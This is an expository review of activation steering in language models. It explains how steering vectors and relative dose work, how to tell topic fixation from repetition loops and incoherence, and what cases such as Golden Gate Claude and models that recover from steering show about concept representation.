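# Repetition, Topic Fixation and Incoherence Under Strong Steering, and What They Show About How Language Models Represent Concepts

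## How steering works and what its strength measures

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal state as it runs, without changing its trained weights or the prompt. A researcher picks a vector that seems to represent some concept or behaviour and adds a multiple of it to that state. A small multiple has little effect, while a moderate one can make the text angrier or more flattering, or turn it towards a topic such as weddings. With a large multiple, the text may keep returning to one subject whatever the user asks, repeat a word endlessly or stop making sense. Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's 2024 demonstration of a chatbot fixated on the Golden Gate Bridge, showed the first of these failures. Researchers sometimes treat such failures as evidence about how models represent concepts. Judging that evidence requires knowing what steering alters and what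 its "strength" measures.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced the present form of the method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They steered the small model GPT-2-XL with the difference between its internal states on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023; usually cited as Rimsky et al., 2024) averaged this difference over hundreds of pairs of prompts instead of using a single pair.

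### One token through a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes a layer as two additions. An attention block gathers information from other positions in the text and adds its result to the stream, then a feed-forward block, which handles each token separately, adds its own. Anything added to the stream at layer 10, including a steering vector, is therefore still a term in the sum at layer 32 unless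 something in between cancels it.

Before each block, a normalisation step copies the stream and rescales the copy to a standard size. The block works on the copy, while the stream itself keeps its length. The block therefore responds only to the relative sizes of the numbers in the stream. Doubling every number leaves the block's input the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

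After the last layer, the model normalises the output once more and compares it with a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each one and dividing each result by their total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The software then chooses a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, usually with some adjustment. One adjustment is temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax; at a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities above become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Another is top-p, which keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to reach a total of p. The chosen token is added to the text and the model runs again on the longer text, so an odd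 choice at one step becomes part of the input at the next.

Sampling settings can affect how much repetition a study counts. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, generated text without sampling so that others could reproduce their outputs. Turner and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.3, which is close to greedy choice because any token with a probability above 0.3 is always chosen if it is the most probable one. But they also used a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score each time it has already appeared. The same steered model could therefore look much more repetitive under Hao and Panda's settings than under Turner's.

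### Where the steering vector comes from

The basic rule is short:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the strength. A negative α pushes the other way.

One way to compute v is to take the difference between mean activations on contrasting texts. Panickssery and colleagues made two copies of each of a set of multiple-choice questions, one ending in the answer letter that showed a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and one ending in the letter that did not. They recorded the activation at the answer letter in each copy, subtracted the second from the first, and averaged the differences over all the questions. The copies differ only in the last letter, so the subtraction should cancel most of what is unrelated to the behaviour. This cancelling seems to matter, because in one test by Turner and colleagues, a vector made by subtracting blank space from "Love" left a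 hateful sentence hateful, while "Love" minus "Hate" turned similar sentences affectionate.

"Difference of means" covers different methods. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had a model write 500 responses that displayed a trait and 500 that did not, then averaged the activations over every token of each response. A vector built that way may include the style and subject matter of whole paragraphs, whereas one built from activations at a single answer letter may include something about answering multiple-choice questions.

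The other common source is a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is a number measuring how active that direction is on the current token, and b is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild x accurately while using few directions at once, so nearly all the f's are zero on any given token. A direction together with its activity is called a feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three such autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the sums accounted for at least 65%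 of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

To steer with a feature, one uses its direction d as v. This doesn't require writing contrasting texts, but someone has to work out what the feature represents, usually by reading the passages on which it is most active. In Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, one of the 131,072 features in a dictionary for layer 15 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B is labelled "Eiffel Tower". A language model wrote that label, which may be correct but still leave out part of what the direction does when added at high strength.

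### Adding, clamping, and where to steer

The rule above adds the same amount whatever the model is already doing. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation, because if the behaviour is already strong in one context and absent in another, the same α leaves the model's activations at different points along the steering direction.

Clamping is the alternative, and it requires a feature whose activity can be measured. Templeton and colleagues split each activation into the part that the autoencoder reconstructs and the part that it misses. They set one feature's activity to a chosen value in the first part, left the second part unchanged, and ran the rest of the model on the new sum. This moves the activation along d by the chosen value minus the current one. If the chosen value is 8, clamping adds 8 where the feature is inactive and 3 where its activity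 is already 5. Adding 8 in both cases would instead bring the activity to 8 in the first and 13 in the second.

Clamping and adding differ less as steering gets stronger. Templeton and colleagues measured clamped values in multiples of the highest activity that the feature reached on the autoencoder's training data, and mostly worked between −10 and 10. At a setting of 10, a feature that naturally sits anywhere between 0 and 1 on that scale gets an addition of between 9 and 10, which is nearly constant. So at the strengths where models fail, results from the two methods are probably more comparable than their definitions suggest, if the amounts added are similar.

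Experiments also differ in which tokens they steer. Templeton and colleagues clamped at every position. Panickssery and colleagues added their vector only to the tokens of the answer that follows the user's prompt. Turner and colleagues added theirs only to the first few tokens of the prompt, having found that a change at the last position reliably broke the syntax.

Most work steers at a single layer, often one that a sweep has shown to be effective. For Llama 2 7B Chat, that was layer 13 and its neighbours. Hao and colleagues chose layer 15 for Llama 3 8B and layer 29 for the 70B version. Steering at several layers is possible, but their effects add up. For example, the residual stream carries a vector added at layer 10 forward to layer 15, so adding the same vector again there roughly doubles the strength from that layer on.

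### Concepts as directions

All of this makes most sense under the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, and that an activation further along a direction has more of that concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are.

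The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and some appear to represent numbers on a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute, because finding one more feature that isn't linear doesn't rule out that others are. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. Their best example is a small network trained on the board game Othello. Simple linear classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at reading from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. The same kind of classifier reached 99% when the categories were "mine" and "yours", which showed that the network did represent the board linearly in those terms.

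Steering can test whether a model uses the information in its activations. A classifier shows only that the information is present, and the model might never use it. If a direction stands for anger and the model's later layers use it to represent anger, then adding the direction should make the text angrier. Turner and colleagues took the success of such additions as stronger evidence for the hypothesis than classifiers provide. Hao and colleagues similarly reasoned that if concepts are directions, linear operations should control behaviour.

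Successful steering gives only limited support to the linear representation hypothesis. A curved arrangement can look straight over a short distance, so a modest push along a straight line might work even if the hypothesis is false. Whether a large push moves activations outside the region where they normally lie, called the activation manifold, is a separate question. Some of the literature is also circular. Lee and colleagues list dozens of papers that cite the hypothesis to justify linear tools such as steering, but when a paper assumes linearity in order to steer, its results are not independent evidence for the hypothesis.

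A more awkward problem for strong steering is that the hypothesis that concepts are directions doesn't specify how far to move along them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) illustrates this with a well-known study of refusal, which computed one vector and used it in two ways. The study added the vector to activations, where its length affects the result, and also removed its direction from them, where its length makes no difference. Both interventions worked, and the study counted both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues object that the two interventions support claims about different mathematical objects, a direction and a vector whose length the hypothesis doesn't specify.

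### From α to relative dose

α is a poor substitute for that scale. If v is twice as long and α is half as large, the model receives the same addition. Published values of α therefore vary widely. Hao and colleagues stopped at 10 in either direction because Llama 3 produced gibberish beyond it, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues ran their curves up to 200. These figures alone don't show which group steered its models more strongly.

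This can affect a study's conclusions. Hao and colleagues varied the number of example pairs used to build a vector and measured how much steering at α = 2 lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With one pair, the score of Llama 3 70B fell by 60% relative to the unsteered model; with 55 pairs, it fell by 7.4%. They attribute the improvement to averaging, which removes noise from the vector. That is plausible, but the average of vectors that point in different directions is also shorter than their average length, and the formula they give adds the average without rescaling it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from weaker steering.

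A better measure compares the length of what goes in with the length of what is already there. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines a relative strength of this kind, here called the relative dose:

η = ‖αv‖ / r

The double bars mean a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and r is the mean length of unsteered activations at the layer being steered. If the added vector has length 8, the relative dose is 8/15, or 0.53, at a layer where r is 15, and 8/27, or 0.30, at a layer where r is 27. The relative dose is little more than half as large at the second layer, even though the vector and α are the same.

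Differences of that size are common because the residual stream is a running sum whose length tends to grow as layers add to it. Turner and colleagues found that activations in the earliest layers of GPT-2-XL are much shorter than those at layer 20. Raj points out that the stream's scale changes with depth and architecture, so α is not comparable between layers or models even when vectors are adjusted to equal length within a layer.

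Normalisation is a further reason to prefer η. The next block receives a rescaled copy of h + αv, and rescaling removes overall size, so dividing the sum by r does not change the block's input. The division leaves the original activation, now of length about 1, plus a vector of length η in the direction of v, so the absolute length of the addition no longer appears.

The relative dose η is an average over tokens, so a token whose activation is shorter than the mean gets a larger push than η indicates. It also doesn't measure how many tokens received the vector. Turner and colleagues added an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at layer 20 and found that at the effective setting, α = 10, the scaled vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. They estimated that about 90% of the stream at those positions then came from the steering vector. The model still wrote readable,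 furious English. But they had added the vector at only two positions near the start of the prompt, so the result doesn't show what a dose of ten at every token would do.

Steering vectors of the same length can also have different effects. When Turner and colleagues replaced the anger vector with random vectors of the same length, the random vectors changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did but had little visible effect on the text.

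## Telling fixation, repetition and incoherence apart

The length of a steering vector doesn't determine its effect on the text, so researchers have to read the output to tell whether steering has gone too far. Papers on steering often use "gibberish" or "collapse" for everything past a certain strength, which groups together outputs as different as a well-written essay about a bridge in reply to a question about tax and a page filled with the letter E.

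Topic fixation is readable text that keeps returning to the steered concept regardless of the prompt. A repetition loop is output that repeats the same token or phrase with little or nothing new in between. Incoherence is output that does not form connected, meaningful text. Repetition loops are nearly always incoherent, but incoherent text often contains no loop.

### Five measurements

Turning these definitions into tests takes five measurements of each output:

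- Repetition is the share of three-word sequences that have already appeared in the text. "The bridge is red and the bridge is tall" contains seven such sequences and one of them is a repeat, so the share is 1/7, or 0.14. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model, found that a share above 0.2 in a short answer usually meant repetition bad enough to spoil it.
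- Presence of the concept can be as simple as a search for the word "Eiffel", although that misses a reference to a large metal structure in Paris. A second language model acting as judge can catch such references.
- Fluency is a judge's rating of how well the text reads, regardless of its subject.
- Instruction following is a judge's rating of whether the text does what the prompt asked.
- A normal ending means that the model finished its last sentence and produced the token that stops generation before it reached the length limit.

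In successful steering, the concept is present and the other four measurements stay close to their values for the unsteered model on the same prompts. Fixation differs mainly in that the model follows instructions less well, though it remains fluent. A single text can't establish fixation, because an unsteered model will also talk about the Golden Gate Bridge if someone asks about San Francisco. The test needs a set of prompts unrelated to the concept. Whether fixation is a failure depends on the goal. Anthropic built Golden Gate Claude to be fixated, but a developer who wanted a slight preference for Paris in travel advice would consider the same behaviour a failure.

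Unsteered models repeat themselves too, so a loop shows up as repetition far above the unsteered level. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) describes such behaviour in ordinary generation, from outright looping to a gradual loss of variety. In *Model vs. User* (2026), which studied steering models towards particular human values over several turns of conversation, three unsteered models had repetition scores between 0.02 and 0.11. Contrastive steering raised the score as high as 0.74, which ordinary repetition can't explain. Smaller increases are harder to interpret, especially for prompts such as recipes, where a good answer repeats phrases.

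### Hard cases

The table applies the measurements to five outputs that a careless definition would misclassify.

| Output | Repetition | Concept | Fluency | Follows instruction | Normal ending | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent essay about a bridge, in reply to a question about tax | Low | Present | High | No | Yes | Topic fixation, if unrelated prompts give the same result |
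| "E E E E" up to the length limit | Very high | Absent | Very low | No | No | Repetition loop and incoherence |
| "Tower iron Paris lattice steel Seine" | Low | Present | Very low | No | Varies | Incoherence, on the steered topic |
| Nothing at all | Undefined | Absent | Undefined | No | Too early | Truncation |
| Fluent summary with invented facts | Low | Often present | High | Partly | Yes | False content |

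Even loops can be harder to detect than the row of E's. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a common kind of detector, which flags a text if it has fewer than 20 characters, the same word six times in a row, or the same character 21 times in a row. They steered Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with a feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" and collected 96 replies to questions such as "Are you sentient?" At one strength, the detector flagged none of the 96 replies, but only 12 had a reasonably varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequence, compared with 89 without steering. Most of the others recycled grammatical phrases, as in "I ponder on the nature of self-examination and its implications. I ponder on…"

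A different feature made the model write fragments of a stock disclaimer with a comma after every word. None of the three rules flagged this output because no word was directly next to its repeat. Measuring the share of repeated three-word sequences would probably catch both cases, so it is a better default than rules about adjacent words.

It would not catch incoherent text that doesn't repeat itself. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features at once and asked for a tomato soup recipe, one output began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and gave its quantities in invented codes such as "Vc. 100+". It kept the layout of a recipe but not the content. A search for such codes found them in 7 of 72 outputs across six prompts, while the three-rule detector flagged 3 of the 72.

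The list of tower words poses a similar problem. *ECHO* (2026) documents a version of it in models damaged by preference optimisation, a form of training that rewards the answers people prefer. In some of these models, a family of related, individually rare words took over the output. No single word dominated, so counting the most frequent token understated the damage. Training caused this damage, not steering, but the count would have the same weakness on steered text.

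An empty answer has no three-word sequences, so its repetition share is zero divided by zero, which a program may record as zero, the best possible score. Very short answers can also make a collection of outputs score well. In one of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's control runs, the detector flagged 54% of outputs although average vocabulary diversity was 17% higher than without steering. Outputs of a few words would explain this, since they leave little room for repetition.

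"Ends normally" has to rule out both texts that run too long and texts that stop too soon. *Steering Under Compression* (2026), a study of steering in compressed models, counts a termination failure when the model produces no end token within 2,048 tokens, when a detector finds consecutive repeats of a phrase, or when a repetition ratio exceeds 0.5. This definition groups overlong texts with loops. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), which steers AI agents working at a command line, checks for text that stops too soon. Its judge counts a truncation when the output breaks off mid-sentence and the agent never completes a sentence afterwards. A short answer passes if its last sentence is complete.

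### Collapse depends on the behaviour and the sign

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, a 2026 study of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, divides failures in free-form text into repetition collapse and truncation collapse and gives a quantitative criterion for each. The study used the contrastive method of Panickssery and colleagues to steer seven behaviours relevant to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Under some conditions the text collapsed abruptly. The study concludes that collapse depends on the strength of steering and on the combination of behaviour and direction, meaning whether steering strengthens or weakens that behaviour. It also reports less collapse when only early tokens receive the steering vector.

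The same α may be a relatively larger change for one behaviour than for another, so the difference between behaviours is weaker evidence than the difference between signs. Adding αv and subtracting it move the activation by exactly the same distance. If only one of them breaks the text, the size of the change can't be the whole explanation.

Other models show the same asymmetry. In *Model vs. User*, contrastive steering of a Qwen model between universalism and power raised repetition only when it pushed towards power, with scores of 0.33 and 0.46. When the values were self-direction and security, repetition rose from 0.09 to about 0.7 in one direction and stayed at the unsteered level in the other. Raj, who measured failure by the loss of accuracy on capability tests, also found that the usable range depended on the direction of steering, as well as on the model, behaviour and layer, across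 four models and seven behaviours.

The division into repetition and truncation suits a study of abrupt collapse, but it has no obvious category for fixation or for the soup recipe. *Agent MechSuits* explicitly makes a similar exclusion by instructing its judge to ignore incoherence. A low collapse rate under such a scheme means that few texts looped or broke off, but the rest may still be incoherent.

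### Steered summaries

Summaries make false content easier to detect, because a reader can compare each one with its source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers, all from three existing datasets. Contrastive vectors pushed the summaries towards or away from a topic, positive sentiment, toxicity or easy reading, at strengths between −5 and 5.

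Steering worked for topic, sentiment and readability, but strengths beyond 2 in either direction substantially reduced quality in every model. Topic scores in Llama 8B rose up to a strength of 2 but had fallen by a strength of 5, because the text was too degraded to have a topic. Steering worked worst for toxicity, since Llama 8B wrote almost nothing toxic below a strength of 2, while its summaries were already getting worse above 1. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the vector had to overcome. Larger models generally lost less quality.

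Braun and colleagues also had a language model score 250 summaries at each strength on scales from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for readability steering, where positive strengths push toward simpler language. "Faithfulness" is accuracy to the source, and "distinct word pairs" is the share of two-word sequences that are different from one another, so a lower value means more repetition.

| Strength | Fluency | Faithfulness | Distinct word pairs |
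|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

At a strength of 0.5, repetition increased but fluency did not fall. The steering was toward simple language, which uses fewer different words, so some of the extra repetition was intended. At a strength of 2, fluency fell by more than half, and the repetition was part of a real failure.

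Braun and colleagues describe two stages of degradation. Models first invent facts that fit the steered property, then at higher strengths repeat words associated with it. Their best evidence for the first stage comes from human readers, who checked 25 news summaries per setting for contradictions with the source. For Llama 3.2 1B, the readers found 4 contradictions without steering, 10 with negative sentiment steering at a strength of −1.5 and 9 with positive sentiment steering at 1.5. Readability steering of the same model gave 7 and 5. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, sentiment steering raised the count from 1 to 3 and 4, which could be chance.

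The stages probably don't always come in this order. In the readability scores above, fluency fell before faithfulness, losing 0.29 between 0 and 1.5 while faithfulness lost 0.09. A model can simplify a sentence without changing the facts, but it is more likely to change them when it makes a summary of bad news cheerful.

In one example from the 1B model, a steered summary contradicted itself, began to repeat a phrase and changed the story, all within a paragraph that still read as English. The article concerned flights over Ukraine by the airline Finnair after the loss of flight MH17. The unsteered summary reported criticism of the airline on social media. With positive steering at 1.5, the summary opened with praise for Finnair's efforts to reassure passengers. It then stated both that the airline continued to fly over Ukraine and that it had decided not to, and twice described its conduct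 as "a great relief for passengers".

The same model's loops at extreme steering strengths don't always contain the steered concept. It wrote one swear word over and over when steered hard towards toxicity, and "and and and" when steered equally hard away from it. A definition of loops that required words related to the concept would exclude the second case.

### Why one score is not enough

Many studies nevertheless reduce all of this to one number. Goodfire, an interpretability company, steered Llama 3.3 70B to talk like a pirate while describing the Andromeda galaxy, and had a language model rate each response from 0 to 100 on whether it was both coherent and pirate-like. A low score could mean that the response described the galaxy clearly but not like a pirate, which calls for more steering, or that it was a jumble of pirate words, which calls for less.

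Scoring coherence separately from the steered behaviour removes only part of that ambiguity, because a loop and a string of unrelated words still get similar coherence scores. A high score for the behaviour doesn't guarantee usable text either. If a model is steered towards English, for example, a loop of English words still counts as English. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steered models between Chinese and English, found that control over the language could look nearly complete after the text had begun to collapse.

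*Genesis Steering* (2026) shows how misleading the behaviour score can be. With one of its vectors, 67% of outputs showed the target behaviour at a strength of −6 and 65% did at −10, but the share of degenerate outputs rose from 0% to 87%. Since 65% and 87% add up to 152%, at least 52% of the outputs at −10 must have both shown the target behaviour and been degenerate.

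## Topic fixation: models that cannot leave one subject

The best-known case of topic fixation is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic made it by turning up a single feature, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* had described the same week.

### Golden Gate Claude

The feature came from the largest of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained. At its strongest, it activated almost only on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several other languages, and it activated on photographs even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. It activated more weakly on other monuments, similar bridges and San Francisco landmarks.

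Templeton and colleagues clamped this feature at 10 times its highest observed activity and asked the model about its physical form. Without steering, the model answered that it was an AI and had no physical form, but with the feature clamped it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic described the steered model as "effectively obsessed" because it mentioned the bridge in reply to almost anything.

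The public version behaved similarly. When users asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic stressed that it had added no hidden prompt and done no extra training. These replies also show that much of the model still worked. It could still recall that the bridge charges a toll and use that fact to give a relevant answer to the question about $10.

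A transcript posted by a user at the time, *golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024), shows how the model handled instructions to stop. When asked why it was obsessed, the model denied any obsession and called its repeated mentions of the bridge an illusion. The user proposed a game in which it could not mention the bridge or San Francisco for ten replies, and the model agreed in a sentence about "the iconic San Francisco bridge". It lost every round and finally wrote that it "clearly cannot resist" the subject. Most of the questions were about the bridge, so the conversation isn't a proper test of fixation. But the model could restate the rule and admit to breaking it, so the instruction clearly affected what it wrote, though not enough to keep the bridge out.

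### The Eiffel Tower on a small model

Louapre tried to reproduce the demonstration in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a layer 15 Eiffel Tower feature whose highest observed activity was 4.77.

His first trials used Neuronpedia's web interface. When he asked "Who are you?" with a coefficient of 8, the model described itself as a large metal structure. At 11 it wrote repetitive gibberish. When he asked for ideas for starting a business, a coefficient of 8 had no obvious effect, except perhaps a leaning towards French food and culture. At 11, the coefficient that had turned the answer to the first question into gibberish, the model clearly mentioned the tower.

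Louapre then tested a range of coefficients on 50 prompts, sampling at a temperature of 1 and generating up to 256 tokens. A second language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on presence of the tower, fluency and instruction following. At low coefficients the tower was absent and the other scores stayed close to 2. The scores changed abruptly when the coefficient reached about half the length of a typical activation at that layer, a relative dose of roughly 0.5. Above that, the tower began to appear, while fluency and instruction following fell. At still higher coefficients the tower disappeared again, because the model was writing strings such as "E E E E E".

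At the best setting in the sweep, the scores were about 0.75 for the tower, 1.5 for instruction following and 1.0 for fluency. At any one coefficient, some prompts produced good answers and others failed completely, so an average fluency of 1.0 can come from a mixture of fluent replies and gibberish.

A larger test used 400 prompts and allowed up to 512 tokens per reply. The steered model scored 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for instruction following and 0.78 for fluency, and 27% of its three-word sequences were repeats. It mentioned the tower more than in the sweep but was less fluent, perhaps because the replies could be twice as long. Louapre compared it with an unsteered model whose system prompt told it to mention the tower in every reply. The prompted model did better on every measure, with a fluency score of 1.55 and a combined score of 1.67, compared with 0.44 for the steered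 model.

One of two changes that helped was clamping the feature to a value instead of adding that value, which made the tower appear more often without reducing fluency or instruction following. If Louapre measured the feature's activity with the autoencoder, where it is never negative, clamping never pushed harder than adding, so extra strength can't explain the gain. He suggests that clamping may counteract other features that suppress the tower, but he did not test this. He notes that AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, found clamping less effective than adding on Gemma models, so the advantage may not extend to other models or concepts.

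Louapre also changed how tokens were sampled, lowering the temperature to 0.5 and applying a repetition penalty of 1.1, which works much like the frequency penalty that Turner and colleagues used. Repetition fell, and both fluency and instruction following improved. The steering was unchanged, so some of the earlier damage must have depended on the sampling settings. The tower appeared just as much, which is a little surprising because the penalty also applies to the word "Eiffel" after its first use. Steering up to eight tower features across four layers brought only marginal further gains.

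### Why Claude tolerated ten times the maximum

Louapre's best coefficient was about twice the feature's highest observed activity. Anthropic's example used 5 to 10 times the maximum, which for his feature would have been a coefficient of about 24 to 48, but he found that anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. He could not explain the difference, and the possible explanations are all conjecture.

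The difference may lie mostly in the units. Setting two features to the same multiple of their highest activity can add vectors of different lengths relative to the activations around them. The Eiffel Tower feature's highest activity, 4.77, is about 32% of a typical activation length of 15, so 10 times the maximum is a relative dose of 3.2. If the bridge feature's highest activity were only 6% of the typical length in Claude, clamping it at 10 times its maximum would give a dose of about 0.6, close to the setting that worked best for Llama. Templeton and colleagues also warn that autoencoders like theirs systematically underestimate how active a feature is, so 10 times the recorded maximum may have been less than 10 times the true one.

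The choice of feature could matter too. Templeton and colleagues found that the strength needed for interesting behaviour varied by feature, and they had millions of features to choose from, while Louapre had only one clear candidate at his layer.

Claude 3 Sonnet may also have withstood steering better because it was larger, but the evidence on size is mixed. Hao and colleagues found that steering Llama 3 8B increased the target answers up to α = 2, while the 70B version continued to respond up to α = 6. The coherence of the larger model's free text also fell more slowly. However, the same α may be relatively weaker in the larger model. In contrast, steering with vectors built from 55 pairs lowered the larger model's MMLU score but raised the smaller model's by about 3%.

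In a separate study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic steered with 29 features related to social bias and politics and found no significant effect on MMLU accuracy at strengths between −5 and 5. This suggests robustness only within that range, which excludes the bridge setting of 10, and a multiple-choice test can miss damage to prose.

### What fixation shows about the concept

Anthropic concluded from the bridge experiment and others like it that features causally shape behaviour and are likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world. The causal claim is well supported, because researchers had labelled the bridge feature from the inputs that activated it, and turning it up in unrelated contexts changed the topic to the bridge.

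Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence than fixation does for the stronger claim that a feature faithfully represents a concept. Templeton and colleagues took a feature that was active on computer functions that add numbers, clamped it at 5 times its maximum, and showed the model a function that multiplied 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs. A vector that only made the model more inclined to talk about addition would be unlikely to produce that error.

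The bridge feature is at most part of the concept. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active features included ones for this bridge, the word "bridge" in many languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. Steering turned up only the first. Templeton and colleagues suspect that they had to push it beyond its normal range because it had to make up for the other features that usually occur with it. If they are right, Golden Gate Claude's internal state was unlike the one that ordinary text about the bridge produces.

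How a concept is divided into features also depends on the dictionary. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Other directions can bring up the same topic. Clamping a feature for transport infrastructure at 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. So when a model keeps talking about bridges, we can't tell from that which direction it was steered in, let alone conclude that the direction is the only one for that concept.

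The label is open to question. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text on which the bridge feature is active is unrelated to the bridge, and that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues agree that features become less specific at weak activity, but they expect strong activity to matter most for behaviour. Both points can be true if weak activity is much more common than strong activity. Steering at 10 avoids the weak range, but no text in the autoencoder's training data had produced activity that high, so applying the label there was an extrapolation, though the model's replies happened to support it.

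Fixation gives even less information about the shape of the representation, because a single clamped value tests only one step along one line. Louapre's sweep covers more of the line. Its tower score rose and then fell, but the fall could come entirely from the collapse of the text, because a string of E's would get a low score whatever the model's internal state was. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that an activation further along a direction has more of the concept.

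Golden Gate Claude's description of itself varied across questions. This is evidence against its having believed it was a bridge, since a belief should be fairly stable. In the posted transcript, the model introduced itself as Claude, an AI created by Anthropic, with no physical form and a particular fascination with the bridge. Steering other features changes the model's description of itself just as easily. For example, clamping a feature associated with AI assistants at −2 made the model describe itself as a person. A simpler reading is that steering changed the model's answers about itself in the same way that it changed its answer about the $10. That doesn't rule out some internal state that works like a belief, but a first-person sentence isn't enough to show one.

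### Models that take it back

Steered models sometimes retract what they have just written. Louapre gives the example "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not." When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature related to hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum, Claude alternated between writing racist text and condemning itself for it. The researchers found this unnerving and thought it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". In a discussion of *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, one commenter recalled that Golden Gate Claude often tried to change the subject and sometimes briefly succeeded.

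A less dramatic explanation is that the model takes its own output as input, like the rest of the conversation, and responds to a mistake in it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and added an unrelated feature at every generated token. For each feature, they looked for a strength at which a judge model would score the model's first attempt about 30 out of 100.

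In one example, McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B towards body positions while it answered the probability question. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75, although the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics. McKenzie and colleagues call such recovery endogenous steering resistance. Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved in only 3.8% of replies, and each of the four smaller models did so in under 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so these figures exclude replies that drifted back to the question without one.

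To find out what triggered the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of derailed replies into fresh, unsteered runs of the same model. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, while about half of the steered ones did. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and the model doesn't need to detect the steering vector. Continued steering makes corrections rarer and less successful.

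What happens after the restart is harder to explain, because the vector is still there. McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text on a separate relevance scale:

| Text under steering | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Written with no on-topic text before it | 8.7 |
| Written after an on-topic passage from an unsteered run | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after a restart | 54.5 |

They conclude that on-topic context accounts for roughly half of the recovery. The unexplained half may be smaller than it looks, because all 447 restarts in this comparison were successful by definition, while the other texts were not selected for success.

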